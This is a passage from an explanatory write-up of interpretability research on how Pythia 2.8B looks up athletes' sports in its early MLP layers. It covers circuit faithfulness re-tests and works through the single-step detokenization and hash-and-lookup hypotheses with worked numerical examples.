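| What remains of the model | Athletes covered | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, all components up to that layer | all 1,500 | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, attention averaged from layer 2 onwards | all 1,500 | 85% | 94% |
| The same, with MLP 1 also averaged | all 1,500 | 81% | 90% |
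| Effective model, with attention also frozen in layers 0 and 1 | two-token names only | 86% | – |

Across all 1,500 athletes, ending at layer 6 instead of layer 15 lowers the figure in every row by eight or nine percentage points. The cuts to the prompt, the attention and MLP 1 together cause a further drop of about the same size.

The 86% in the last row covers a different group of athletes, whom the team selected for having two-token names, so it doesn't show that freezing the attention improved the circuit. Those names may be easier because the model has fewer tokens to combine and is less likely to have recognized the athlete before the last token, where the probe always reads. The group is also small, and the team repeated its probe experiments on these athletes with ten random splits because the results were fairly noisy. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence.

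### Testing the circuit with another ablation

In these tests, the removed attention heads and MLP 1 contributed only an average output. The accuracies show that the reduced circuit can pick the right sport under those conditions, but do not measure how much of the full model's preference for that sport comes through this circuit, because other components might carry the same information.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit to find out how much its measured faithfulness depends on the details of the test. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. The three were outside the Google DeepMind team, although Chughtai had also worked with Nanda on factual recall.

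The researchers ran Pythia on a prompt about one athlete, such as the football player Phil Simms, and left the signals on the circuit's connections unchanged. They replaced the signals on all other connections, in one version with averages and in another with signals from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, such as Babe Ruth. Then they checked which of the three sports had the highest logit at the end of the prompt.

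With signals from the other athlete, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Replacing the signals throughout the whole model with averages gave an accuracy of roughly 33%, as expected when no information about the athlete is left.

Miller and colleagues attribute the 0% to the replacement signals, which come from an athlete who always plays a different sport and therefore favor a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the circuit raises the football logit for Simms by 2 relative to baseball, and the rest of the model raises it by another 3. Replacing the rest of the model's contribution with an average that favors neither sport leaves football ahead by 2. Replacing it with the contribution for Babe Ruth, which favors baseball by 3, puts baseball ahead by 1. The circuit's output is identical in both cases, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

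The accuracy of 0% has two possible explanations, which the result does not distinguish. The components outside the circuit may outweigh it for every athlete, as the simple picture implies. The circuit's own MLPs also receive some of the replaced signals, which could disrupt the lookup itself. For instance, an attention head in layer 3 that still reflects Babe Ruth feeds into MLP 4.

Miller and colleagues concluded that their result does not refute the original hypothesis, because the Google DeepMind team was trying to find where recall happens and had not claimed to find the full circuit. This seems right, but the result is still evidence against treating the reduced circuit as a nearly complete account of how Pythia produces "basketball".

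The two groups also did not test quite the same thing. The code for the re-test is part of AutoCircuit, a software library that Miller and colleagues released with their paper. Its documentation, auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, calls the exact set of connections in the circuit "somewhat ambiguous", because the original work concentrated on probes. Miller and colleagues therefore had to decide what to include. They kept:

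- the embeddings, MLP 0 and all heads of layers 0 and 1 at the name tokens
- every MLP up to layer 15 at the last name token, including MLP 1
- L16H20 and five later heads, which carry the sport to the end of the prompt

This includes considerably more than the effective model, which ends at layer 6 and uses a readout in place of the heads. A comment in the code gives the range of MLPs as layers 2 to 8, but the code includes those up to layer 15. The re-test also used three-token names, because there were more of them, whereas the Google DeepMind team had shown only for two-token names that the assembled name is a plain sum. The code requires a version of Pythia 2.8B trained on deduplicated text, while the original posts specify only Pythia 2.8B. auto_circuit also includes a second version of the circuit without the extraction heads, intended to make the original probe results easier to reproduce.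 The 0% result is for the version with the heads, so it doesn't contradict the 85% and 94% that the team obtained with a probe.

Other circuits showed a similar sensitivity. The best-studied one, in GPT-2, selects which of two names completes a sentence. The original study reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues changed the test in several reasonable ways and got very different figures. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name was larger than the full model's. Using signals from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Scores also varied widely from one sentence to the next.

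Part of the reason is that the choice of ablation changes the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the letters so far are x's. Its weights were compiled from a known program, so how it worked was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit. Replacing its signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection can be left out. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests whether the model needs the signal at all, while swapping tests only whether it needs the parts that vary between inputs.

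The athlete circuit has the same property. Because the team replaced the removed components with averages, the circuit did not have to compute that the person is an athlete or that the answer should be a sport. This may be why removing MLP 1 had so little effect. A test that set those components to zero would have required a larger circuit.

The re-test leaves the case for studying MLPs 2 to 6 mostly intact, because that case depends on what these layers can do with very little input. The effective model's only information about the athlete is two name vectors. A classifier trained on the sum of those vectors gets only about half the sports right, while the five MLPs raise this to 86% with a readout taken from the model's own weights. Neither the MLPs nor the readout was trained further for the task, so the additional knowledge must already have been in the MLPs. These five layers therefore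 contain a working lookup, though Pythia may well look up the same sports elsewhere.

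## First hypothesis: single neurons that detect whole names

MLPs 2 to 6 receive a two-token name as the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. A linear detector can't accept Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan while rejecting both Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the two pairs always have the same total score. Suppose the detector should score basketball players above 1 and it adds 0.6 for Michael, 0.5 for Tim, 0.7 for Jordan and 0.6 for Duncan. The two real players score 1.3 and 1.1, but Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan both score 1.2. Lowering Michael Duncan to 0.5 without changing the real players' scores would raise Tim Jordan to 1.9.

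The input to each neuron in MLP 2 is linear in the same way, apart from the rescaling before the layer, so the neuron needs its GELU curve to distinguish the real players from both recombinations.

### An AND in one neuron

One neuron is enough to recognize one name. Let is_michael be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let is_jordan do the same for the surname. The neuron computes

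ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone.

| Name | is_michael | is_jordan | Sum minus 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron outputs 1 only when both parts of the name match, so it computes a logical AND. Pythia uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so the same neuron would output 0.84 for Michael Jordan and −0.16 for Keith Smith. Multiplying the input weights and the constant by four brings the outputs very close to 4, 0, 0 and 0.

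If Pythia had one such neuron for each athlete, researchers could find the Jordan neuron and check that its output weights point towards basketball. But a model that stores facts about more people than it has neurons can't dedicate a neuron to each person. The Google DeepMind team therefore looked for a scheme in which athletes share neurons.

### Sharing neurons between names

Evidence of such sharing already existed for ordinary phrases. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to a phrase such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. They tried 21 phrases and found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors", but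 16 of its 20 strongest activations in ten billion tokens of text were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

A neuron like this can't reliably signal "social security" by itself. But when Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons that all respond to the phrase, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The neurons' other triggers differ, so only this phrase activates all three strongly.

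This arrangement suits names as well as phrases. Only one name can end on a given token, so later layers only need to distinguish a strong total from weaker ones, which is easy for a curve with a threshold. An AND neuron needs a negative constant, and larger input weights make its threshold sharper. Gurnee and colleagues found that large input weights and large negative constants are most typical of the early layers, which also fits this arrangement. They used probes to show that a neuron's activity tracks a phrase, but this doesn't establish whether the neuron computes the AND itself or receives the result from an earlier layer.

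Under the single-step detokenization hypothesis, many neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 would each read the two name vectors directly, use their GELU curves to compute an AND for each of many athletes, and write out every fact the model knows about those athletes. Many neurons would handle each athlete. Nanda and colleagues write in their overview that each name would correspond to a unique subset of neurons firing above some threshold.

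If each name activated 5 neurons out of 100, there would be about 75 million possible subsets, more than enough for each name to have its own. The difficulty is noise, which comes from two sources.

A neuron that detects both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would ideally compute (Michael and Jordan) or (Tim and Duncan). This is hard for a single neuron, but it can easily compute (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan), which makes it also fire for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A neuron that detects ten athletes with no names in common would fire for 100 combinations of first and last names, and 90 of them would be false alarms. The neuron also has only one set of output weights, so whenever it fires for Michael Jordan, it outputs Tim Duncan's facts too.

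The hypothesis relies on the noise from other athletes averaging out over several neurons. Suppose each neuron that fires for Jordan also fires for two other athletes, picked at random from the three sports, and whenever it fires, it adds one unit towards the sport of each of its three athletes. With a single neuron, basketball gets one unit from Jordan, but the other two athletes may both play baseball, which then wins by two units to one. If there are ten such neurons and Jordan is the only athlete they all fire for, basketball gets ten units from him, and the other twenty units are spread at random over the three sports. Those twenty typically leave a gap of only about four units between any two sports, so basketball nearly always wins.

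Nanda and colleagues deliberately stated the hypothesis in a strong form so that experiments could refute it, and did not expect it to be exactly right. They also described their hypotheses as fairly idiosyncratic products of Nanda's intuition, and said many others were possible. Refuting this one therefore rules out a simple and attractive scheme, but leaves many others.

It makes three predictions:

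- MLPs 2 to 6 work in parallel and do not use each other's output. A single layer with enough neurons could do the whole job, and the model would have five only because it needs more neurons.
- The same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete, since the AND that recognizes the name is the same whichever fact the prompt asks for.
- The neurons that write the sport compute the AND themselves, with their own GELU curves.

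### Cutting the connections between layers

To test whether the layers work in parallel, the Google DeepMind team cut the connections between them one at a time. The five MLPs have ten connections, each from an earlier layer to a later one. To cut the connection from MLP 2 to MLP 4, for example, the team gave MLP 4 the average output of MLP 2 instead of MLP 2's output for the specific athlete. The attention heads that later extract the sport still received MLP 2's actual output. If MLP 4 depends only on the name vectors, cutting this connection should make no difference.

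The team measured the accuracy of the L16H20 readout after layer 6, the full model's accuracy and loss, and how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original ones. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut connections from MLP 2. This contradicts the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which later MLPs don't use what MLP 2 adds.

The team considered this only weak evidence against single-step detokenization, though, because the later layers might depend on MLP 2 for an uninteresting reason. Suppose MLP 2 does nothing except double the surname's vector. Training would then adapt the later layers to doubled surnames. For example, a neuron in MLP 3 might have input weights that give 1 for " Michael" and 0.5 for " Jordan" before doubling. With the doubling, its input for Michael Jordan is

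1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 1

Now cut the connection from MLP 2 to MLP 3. MLP 3 gets the surname once, plus an average over all athletes' surnames, which contains almost nothing of " Jordan". The input drops to about

1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5

The neuron's response falls by roughly half, even though MLP 2 never recognized a name or looked up a fact. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a version of the hypothesis in which MLP 2 applies a fixed transformation to each name, and each detector still computes its own AND from the slightly altered name vectors.

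On the forum, a reader of Nanda and colleagues' work suggested another parallel scheme, in which the five layers all do the same computation but mix their features differently, so the model becomes more confident with each layer. Nanda replied that the layers "compose importantly with each other" and do not seem to be doing the same thing in parallel. The damage from cutting the connections between layers is evidence against a scheme in which no layer uses another's output. But the experiment can't show what the layers pass on, and Nanda's team had described how a fixed transformation could produce the same damage.

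### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

The team next tested whether the same neurons matter for different facts. Collecting several facts that Pythia knew about many athletes proved difficult, so the team chose one athlete, Michael Jordan, and found nine. Google DeepMind lists them in a footnote:

- his sport (basketball)
- the state where he went to college (North Carolina)
- the year of his NBA draft (1984)
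- his team (the Chicago Bulls)
- the team in which he holds a majority stake (the Charlotte Hornets)
- a film he starred in (*Space Jam*)
- his league (the NBA)
- a year in which he was an Olympic player for the United States (1992)
- his shirt number (23)

Some of these facts are out of date, but the experiment only concerns what the model would predict. For each fact, the researchers measured the probability of the first token of the answer, such as " Chicago" for Jordan's team. Then, for each of the roughly 50,000 neurons in MLPs 2 to 6, one at a time, they replaced its activation at " Jordan" with its average at the last name token over all 1,500 athletes. This gave nine numbers per neuron, one for the change in the log probability of each correct answer.

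For each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine facts, the team calculated the correlation between the neurons' effects on one fact and their effects on the other. If the hypothesis is right, a neuron that has a large effect on "basketball" should also have a large effect on "Chicago", and the correlations should be high.

The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year and the Olympics year. Nanda suspected that this was because both answers are years, but had not predicted it and had no good explanation for it. The correlations were low even between closely related facts. Someone who plays in the NBA plays basketball, yet the neurons that mattered for "NBA" were mostly not the ones that mattered for "basketball". The results were similar when the team replaced each neuron's activation with its values for other athletes instead of an average.

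The team noted that the effect of removing a single neuron can be hard to interpret if other neurons compensate. But under the hypothesis, the detectors are independent of each other, so removing them one by one should work. The team also noted that a correlation coefficient can hide structure in the data, so it inspected the scatter plots and saw no apparent relation there either. A larger limitation is that the experiment covers only one very famous athlete. The model may store facts about Jordan differently from facts about a little-known baseball player.

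The result rules out neurons that detect Jordan's full name and output all the facts about him at once, at least as the main way Pythia recalls these facts. There could still be neurons that detect the full name and output only one or two facts. This version is less appealing because the model would need different neurons to detect the same name for the sport, the team and the draft year. The original hypothesis was attractive partly because the model would only need to detect the name once.

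### Neurons tied to one entity in another model

Later research suggests that a single neuron can broadly affect what some models recall about a person or place. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 popular entities, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". The paper calls these neurons entity cells. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the cells were in layers 0 to 5, roughly where Pythia looks up athletes.

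To test whether recall depended on a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers as low as −3. For Barack Obama's cell, this reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 but hardly changed the score for Trump. By their test, 131 of the 200 cells substantially reduced recall about the matching entity without destabilizing the model. Activating a cell could also restore recall when the name was missing. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that token the average vector of many entities, and then turned on one cell. The correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63% of the questions it could answer with the real name, compared with 2% when they turned on another entity's cell.

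This looks much more like the first half of single-step detokenization than anything in the athlete study, but several details limit the comparison. Multiplying an activation by −3 writes the opposite of the neuron's contribution at three times the strength, which could disrupt recall even if the model would manage well without the neuron. In the activation experiment, the researchers chose the best strength for each entity, from settings up to 200 times the distance between the normal value and the average. They acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. They also used only two questions per entity, and the effects were much weaker and less consistent in other model families.

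Many of the entities have one-word names, such as Paris, so recognizing them may not require an AND. For the 48 people, 26 cells passed the removal test, a smaller share than for the places. The 26 include the cells for Michael Jackson and Will Smith, whose first names and surnames are both common. But the researchers also list one cell for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. Those cells seem to respond to the last word of a name rather than the whole name.

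Even if the Qwen results hold up, they don't support the hypothesis. Yona and colleagues suggest that a cell points the model towards a particular entity, and that other circuits, spread over many components, then supply the facts. Single-step detokenization has no such later stage. In Pythia, a neuron that controlled access to all nine facts about Jordan should have stood out in every scatter plot. Both findings may be right, since the models differ and a network might have dedicated neurons for very prominent entities and shared neurons for the rest. Single neurons can also be useful units of analysis in other circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified small sets of neurons that map a city to its state.

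### Where the AND is computed

The remaining prediction is that the neurons that write directly to L16H20, the attention head that reads the sport, compute the AND themselves. Firing only for Michael Jordan doesn't show that a neuron computes the AND, because an earlier neuron may have detected the name and passed on the result. The Google DeepMind team used a measure called the non-linear excess to tell these cases apart.

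Let A mean that the first name is Michael, and B that the surname is Jordan. For any number in the model, such as a neuron's activation, the non-linear excess is

E(A∧B) − E(¬A∧B) − E(A∧¬B) + E(¬A∧¬B)

Here E is the average over all names of the given kind, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first term is the value for Michael Jordan. The second is the average for other Jordans, such as Keith Jordan, and the third is the average for other Michaels, such as Michael Smith. The last term is the average for names with neither part, and it serves as a baseline because a neuron's typical activation may be far from zero. Subtracting this baseline from each of the other three terms and then taking the excess gives the formula above.

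| Type of neuron | Michael Jordan | Other Jordans | Other Michaels | Neither | Non-linear excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Linear (3, plus 2 for Michael, plus 1 for Jordan) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 − 4 − 5 + 3 = 0 |

The linear neuron in the table is most active for Michael Jordan, but its excess is zero because adding the separate effects of the first and last names fully accounts for its higher activation. The excess is positive only if the two names together raise the activation by more than the sum of their separate effects.

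The team paired every first name with every surname from its athletes with two-token names, which gave roughly 10,000 combinations. For each athlete, one combination is the real name, about 100 share only the surname, about 100 share only the first name, and nearly all the rest share neither. The team then calculated every neuron's excess both just before and just after its GELU activation function.

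The neuron from the start of this section shows why both figures are necessary. Before the curve, its values for the four kinds of name are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so its excess is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. The curve changes the −1 to 0, which raises the excess to 1, so this neuron has computed the AND. A neuron in a later layer that only passes on the result might have values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 both before and after the curve. Its excess is already 1 before the curve, and the curve doesn't change it.

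For each athlete, the team multiplied the increase in excess across each neuron's curve by the neuron's direct effect on what L16H20 reads. They summed these products over all neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 and compared the sum with the total non-linear excess in the readout. If every neuron that writes to the head computed its own AND, the two numbers should be about equal.

The sum was usually much smaller than the total excess, with a median share of about 23%, although athletes with a larger total excess also tended to have a larger sum. The team used the median because the total was sometimes zero or negative, which makes a ratio meaningless. So most of the name-specific signal these neurons write is already present, in some form, in what they receive from earlier layers.

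Several choices in the calculation could affect the figure. Many neurons had a negative excess before the GELU curve, which then set all their values close to zero. Going from −1 to 0 would count as a gain of 1, even though the neuron writes almost nothing. The team therefore treated negative starting values as zero and left out neurons whose excess did not increase. It acknowledged that this might be unprincipled. GELU dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, and a model could use that dip to compute an AND. Attempts to allow for this did not bring the share close to 100%. The team was also unsure how to filter and combine the neurons, and was wary of relying heavily on what it called a "difference of difference of differences". The share stayed far below 100% under the variations the team tried, and this matters more than the exact figure of 23%.

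This experiment also counts against the version of the hypothesis that cutting the connections did not rule out. If MLP 2 only doubled the surname, or applied any other fixed transformation to each name separately, its output would still be a sum of one part for " Michael" and one for " Jordan", which has a non-linear excess of zero. The neurons in MLP 3 would also start with zero excess, so the curves of the neurons that write to L16H20 would have to supply nearly all of it. They do not, so an earlier layer must already have produced something that depends on the combination of names.

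The earlier layers could still be passing on the sport itself. Some neurons in the early MLPs might recognize a name and write "basketball", while later ones only strengthen that signal. The team notes that these boosting neurons should fail this test, because they amplify an AND that other neurons have computed. The baseball neuron in layer 5 is partly an example. Whole-name detectors could therefore exist as part of a longer process, and Nanda and colleagues allow that the hypothesis may contain "kernels of truth". But the detectors would have to use largely different neurons for different facts, and later layers would have to process their output before the attention heads read it. This process would take more than one step, and it would still be unclear what the intermediate layers compute from a name before its sport is fully readable.

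## Second hypothesis: hashing the name before looking it up

If no single neuron maps a name directly to all the facts about the athlete, the early MLPs might prepare the name so that later MLPs can look it up more easily. The Google DeepMind team called this idea hash and lookup. Roughly, MLPs 2 to 4 would turn each name into a code almost unrelated to every other name's code, and MLPs 5 and 6 would map the codes to sports. After single-step detokenization had failed, the team thought this was the simplest explanation for why the model would need an intermediate step.

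### Hash functions and hash tables

A hash function takes any input and returns an output that looks random, although the same input always gives the same output. For example, it might turn "Michael Jordan" into 7203 and "Michael Smith" into 418, and you couldn't tell from those numbers that the names share a word.

A hash table uses a hash function to store data. To record that Michael Jordan plays basketball, a program computes 7203 from his name and writes "basketball" in slot 7203. To find the sport later, it computes 7203 again and reads the slot. The hash function contains no facts, and it works just as well for an invented name, whose slot is empty. In Pythia, the early MLPs would act as the hash function, and all five layers together as the hash table.

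The codes in Pythia would be vectors, and unrelated codes would be orthogonal (at right angles). The summed names that enter MLP 2 don't have this property. Suppose the vectors for " Michael", " Jordan" and " Smith" have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. But two people who share a first name are hardly more likely to play the same sport, so a good hash would bring the similarity close to 0. Pythia has plenty of room for such codes, because two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, positive or negative.

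Hashing would make the lookup simple. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the codes of some baseball players, each of length 1. A neuron can recognize all of these players if its input weights are the sum of their codes:

w = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …

For the first player, the neuron computes

w · h₁ = 1 + h₂ · h₁ + h₃ · h₁ + …

Every term after the 1 is close to 0, and for someone who isn't on the list, all the terms are. So the neuron can fire when the sum is above a threshold such as 0.5, and push towards baseball. If its input were the summed names instead, a neuron that fired for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also have to fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

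The small terms add up when the list is long. With random codes for 500 players, they typically come to about 0.44, so a threshold of 0.5 would misclassify about one name in eight. If ten neurons each handled 50 players, the typical error would fall to 0.14, and each neuron would rarely misclassify anyone. So even this simple scheme works better when many neurons share the lookup. The team noted that more complex schemes, not organized around single neurons, might suffer less interference, and saw signs that Pythia's lookup was of this kind.

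The hypothesis fits the results that counted against single-step detokenization. The later layers would need the codes from the earlier ones, so cutting the connections between layers should do damage. Different facts about Jordan could also depend on different neurons. One neuron might add up the codes of basketball players, and another the codes of people who play for a team in Chicago.

A different kind of trained network does recall information by hashing. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. They trained it to read pairs such as A 6, B 3 and C 7, then give the matching number when a letter appeared again. The model learned matrices that compress each token's vector while keeping different tokens nearly orthogonal. The memory this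 requires grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but only logarithmically with vocabulary size.

Mamba's hash is linear and preserves similarity. This is enough for its task because each key is a single token, already distinct from the others. A linear hash of Pythia's summed names would preserve the unwanted overlap between Michael Jordan and Michael Smith, so Pythia's MLPs would have to hash non-linearly.

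### The strong form and the partial form

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that the hashing layers do not depend on the training data. They would treat Michael Jordan and an unknown Keith Jordan the same way, and their output would contain no information about anyone's sport. All the knowledge would be in the lookup layers. Hashing would also be easier than lookup. The Google DeepMind team thought even an MLP with random weights should hash reasonably well, since it only has to drown out the existing structure.

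The team doubted the strong form of the hypothesis before testing it. Even if the early layers hashed names at random at some point in training, further training would probably make the codes of known people more prominent and more orthogonal to everything else. It would also tend to store some facts in those layers, because their weights would otherwise go to waste.

In the partial form of the hypothesis, the mechanism is still mostly hash and lookup, but the early layers also write some information about the sport, which the lookup layers then strengthen considerably.

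### Reading the sport after each layer

If the strong form is right, a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport should not improve until the lookup begins, and then it should rise abruptly. To check this, the team fitted a new probe after each layer of the effective model and again tested it on the held-out 20% of two-token athletes.

The test athletes appeared in Pythia's training data but not in the probe's. A probe can memorise which random code goes with which sport for the athletes it was trained on, but this doesn't help it classify other athletes. Its accuracy on the test athletes can improve much only if a layer adds something that players of the same sport have in common.

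The probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from the 50% it reached on the summed names, and it was already rising in the layers that were supposed to be only hashing. Probes on the full model gave similar results. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore false. Accuracy rose more from layer 4 to layer 5, which suggests that layer 5 specializes somewhat in lookup. The team attributed part of this jump to a single neuron that responds to baseball players.

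This result fits the partial form, but it would also fit a model with no hashing stage, in which each of the five layers looks up part of the answer and layer 5 happens to contribute the most.

### Known and unknown names

A hash that ignores the training data should also treat known and unknown people alike. The team again made every combination of its athletes' first names and surnames, this time sorting them into known and unknown names. Some of the names sorted as unknown probably belong to known people, but the team googled a sample and didn't expect the errors to affect the result much.

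The MLPs produced noticeably longer output vectors for known names. Even MLP 1 did, which surprised the team because the effective model doesn't include that layer. The longer MLP 1 outputs may be related to the layer's apparent role in helping later heads detect athletes. Researchers later found features for known and unknown people in other models.

The difference in length is further evidence against the strong form, but Nanda and colleagues considered it weak because a model could hash every name and still hash the common ones more efficiently. A longer vector also needn't contain the person's sport, since it might reflect only that the model has often seen the two tokens together.

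### Breaking the linear structure

The evidence in favor of hashing comes from a test of how far the MLPs depart from simply adding up the parts of a name. Let M(name) be an MLP layer's output for a name. If the layer treated the two parts of the name separately, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The Google DeepMind team measured how far apart the totals were:

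|M(Michael Jordan) + M(Tim Duncan) − M(Michael Duncan) − M(Tim Jordan)|

To give this distance a baseline, the team divided it by the distance they got when they replaced Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan with two arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer has fully preserved the linear structure, and a ratio of 1 means that, by this measure, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no more related to the real players than any other unknown names are.

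For most of the five MLPs the ratio was between 60% and 70%, with MLP 2 slightly lower than the others. In the residual stream it rose from about 30% after layer 2 to about 50% after layer 6. The stream is more linear than the MLP outputs, and so has a lower ratio, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. The summed names that enter MLP 2 have a ratio of exactly 0 and remain in the stream, where they increase the ratio's denominator but not its numerator.

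Any MLP breaks linear structure to some extent because its neurons are non-linear. To see how much of the effect came from training, the team randomly shuffled the MLPs' weights and constants and ran the model again. The ratio fell to between 20% and 40%, which indicates that training made the layers much better at separating names that share a part. The result also suggests that random layers are worse hash functions than the team had supposed.

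The team repeated the test on pairs of unknown names, swapping their surnames in the same way, and found no significant change. This is expected of a hash function, which has to work on any name. Neurons that respond only to known athletes would not explain it.

The team called the result unsurprising evidence that some hashing happens. It doesn't show that hashing is the only or even the main function of the early MLPs, because a layer that looks up facts about specific people must also break the linear structure.

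They thought this was useful to know for another reason. Suppose a model represents both "this is a mathematical text" and "this token is 'the'" as directions in the residual stream. The next MLP will probably produce some signal for the combination, whether or not that signal is useful. Researchers who find a feature for "the" in mathematical texts therefore shouldn't assume that the model uses it.

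### The baseball neuron

The neuron that contributes to the jump in layer 5 is L5N6045 (neuron 6045 of MLP 5), the baseball neuron used earlier as an example of signal boosting. It was the most notable of several meaningful single neurons that the team found in what otherwise looked like a diffuse computation. The team measured how well it separates baseball players from other athletes using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the neuron is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete. L5N6045 scored 89.3%, compared with 50% for chance. Google DeepMind gives the figure as 88.7% elsewhere in the same post.

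Through head L16H20, the neuron raises the score for baseball and lowers the score for football. Mean ablation raised the full model's loss on baseball players to 0.284, while zero ablation raised it to 0.559, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% for "baseball".

The two figures differ because mean ablation keeps the neuron's average push towards baseball, while zero ablation removes it for every player. So 0.284 better measures how much the neuron's information about particular players matters.

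The directions the neuron reads and writes overlap, which had already suggested that it partly boosts an existing signal. The direction it reads also has a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the direction that raises the baseball logit through L16H20, and 0.184 with the one that raises baseball relative to the other sports. Both values are about ten times what we would expect from random directions in 2,560 dimensions.

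To check whether the neuron only amplified an existing baseball signal, the team removed three directions from its input weights: the neuron's own output direction and the two that act through the head. The neuron could then no longer respond to a baseball signal along any of them. If it were only amplifying such a signal, its AUC should have fallen to around 50%, but it fell only from 88.7% to 83%.

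So the neuron reads something else that distinguishes baseball players. It could be adding up the codes of individual players, as in the hash and lookup hypothesis. Or earlier layers might write "plays baseball" in a fourth direction, which the neuron translates into the one that L16H20 reads. Removing three directions can't rule this out.

On ordinary text, L5N6045 doesn't seem to represent only baseball, though the team didn't investigate this in detail. In a set of Google News articles, it was active in contexts similar to baseball, and to some extent for certain other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links", and on " goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team couldn't easily find out which article the heading came from. If the article was about baseball, the neuron might have been reflecting its topic.

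A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that " goal" makes sense as a sign that the text isn't about American football, since the neuron also lowers the football score. This is plausible, but American football has field goals, and the neuron has no access to the "keeping" that follows. It would need information from earlier text to distinguish the two kinds of football.

A distributed circuit can still contain a useful neuron. Arora and colleagues later showed that individual MLP neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. But L5N6045 can't do the whole lookup by itself, even for baseball, because the model usually still answers "baseball" without it.

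### An experiment undone by noise

To test whether the baseball neuron looks up individual athletes, the team tried to remove everything that athletes have in common. For each athlete, they kept only the part of the residual stream vector orthogonal to the vectors of the roughly 1,500 other athletes. This removed around 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. They then applied the baseball neuron to what remained.

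Many athletes share the fact "plays baseball", so the projection was supposed to delete it and leave only what is unique to each person. If the neuron could still pick out baseball players, it would have to be recognizing them one by one. Its AUC was about 60%, much lower than before but clearly above chance. Nanda was excited by this at first, but later realized it might be an illusion.

The problem is that the projection doesn't fully delete what the athletes share. Suppose we describe two baseball players with three numbers each. The first number represents baseball, and the other two are noise that is specific to one player:

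Player A = (1, 1, 0)

Player B = (1, 0, 1)

To make B orthogonal to A, we subtract half of A from B, which gives (0.5, −0.5, 1). The first number is smaller but not 0, so a neuron that reads only this number still responds to B as a baseball player, without using any information specific to B. Player A's vector isn't purely the baseball direction, so making B orthogonal to it doesn't completely remove that direction from B.

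Projecting out more players removes more of the baseball part, but only slowly if there is a lot of noise. If each player's noise is ten times as long as the baseball part and points in its own direction, a sixth of the baseball part remains after we project out 500 other baseball players. That remainder could easily produce an AUC of 60%, so the experiment can't distinguish a neuron that looks up individual players from one that boosts a shared signal.

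The team still included the experiment in its third post, as a lesson for other researchers. In a footnote, Nanda admits that a co-author considered the alternative explanation "obvious all along". The overview by Nanda and colleagues still lists the result among the findings about the neuron, as "maybe" suggesting a lookup table. The result doesn't deserve any weight.

### Why the partial form is hard to refute

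Two of the strong form's risky predictions failed. The partial form makes few such predictions, which is the main reason it survived. It allows the early layers to contain some information about the sport, so a probe that works after layer 3 doesn't contradict it. It also allows the early layers to treat known names differently, and the later layers to boost existing signals as well as look things up. The Google DeepMind team wrote that its evidence broadly supports the partial form but that the hypothesis is "extremely hard to falsify".

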